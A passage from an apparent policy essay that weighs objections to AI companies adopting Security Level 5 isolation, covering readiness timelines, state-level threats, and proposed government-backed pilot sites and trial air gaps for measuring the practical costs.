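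The group's other reply is that companies need not isolate themselves yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets the goal of being able to activate SL5 within three to six months of a decision. Nevo argues that developing this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is a good answer to objections about preparing, but it does not make working in isolation any easier afterwards. The change would also be large, since most leading AI companies are still vulnerable to highly capable states, according to IAPS's *After Mythos*. A company that had never worked in isolation would discover missing packages and slow approvals during those months, probably with rivals close behind.

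Trials could test some of these arguments with measurements. Nevo proposes small government-backed pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could record how long each patch takes to arrive and how often screening blocks a legitimate file. They would provide less evidence about importing training data, so a company would also need to have one of its own research teams work behind a trial air gap for a few months and log everything the team asks to bring in.
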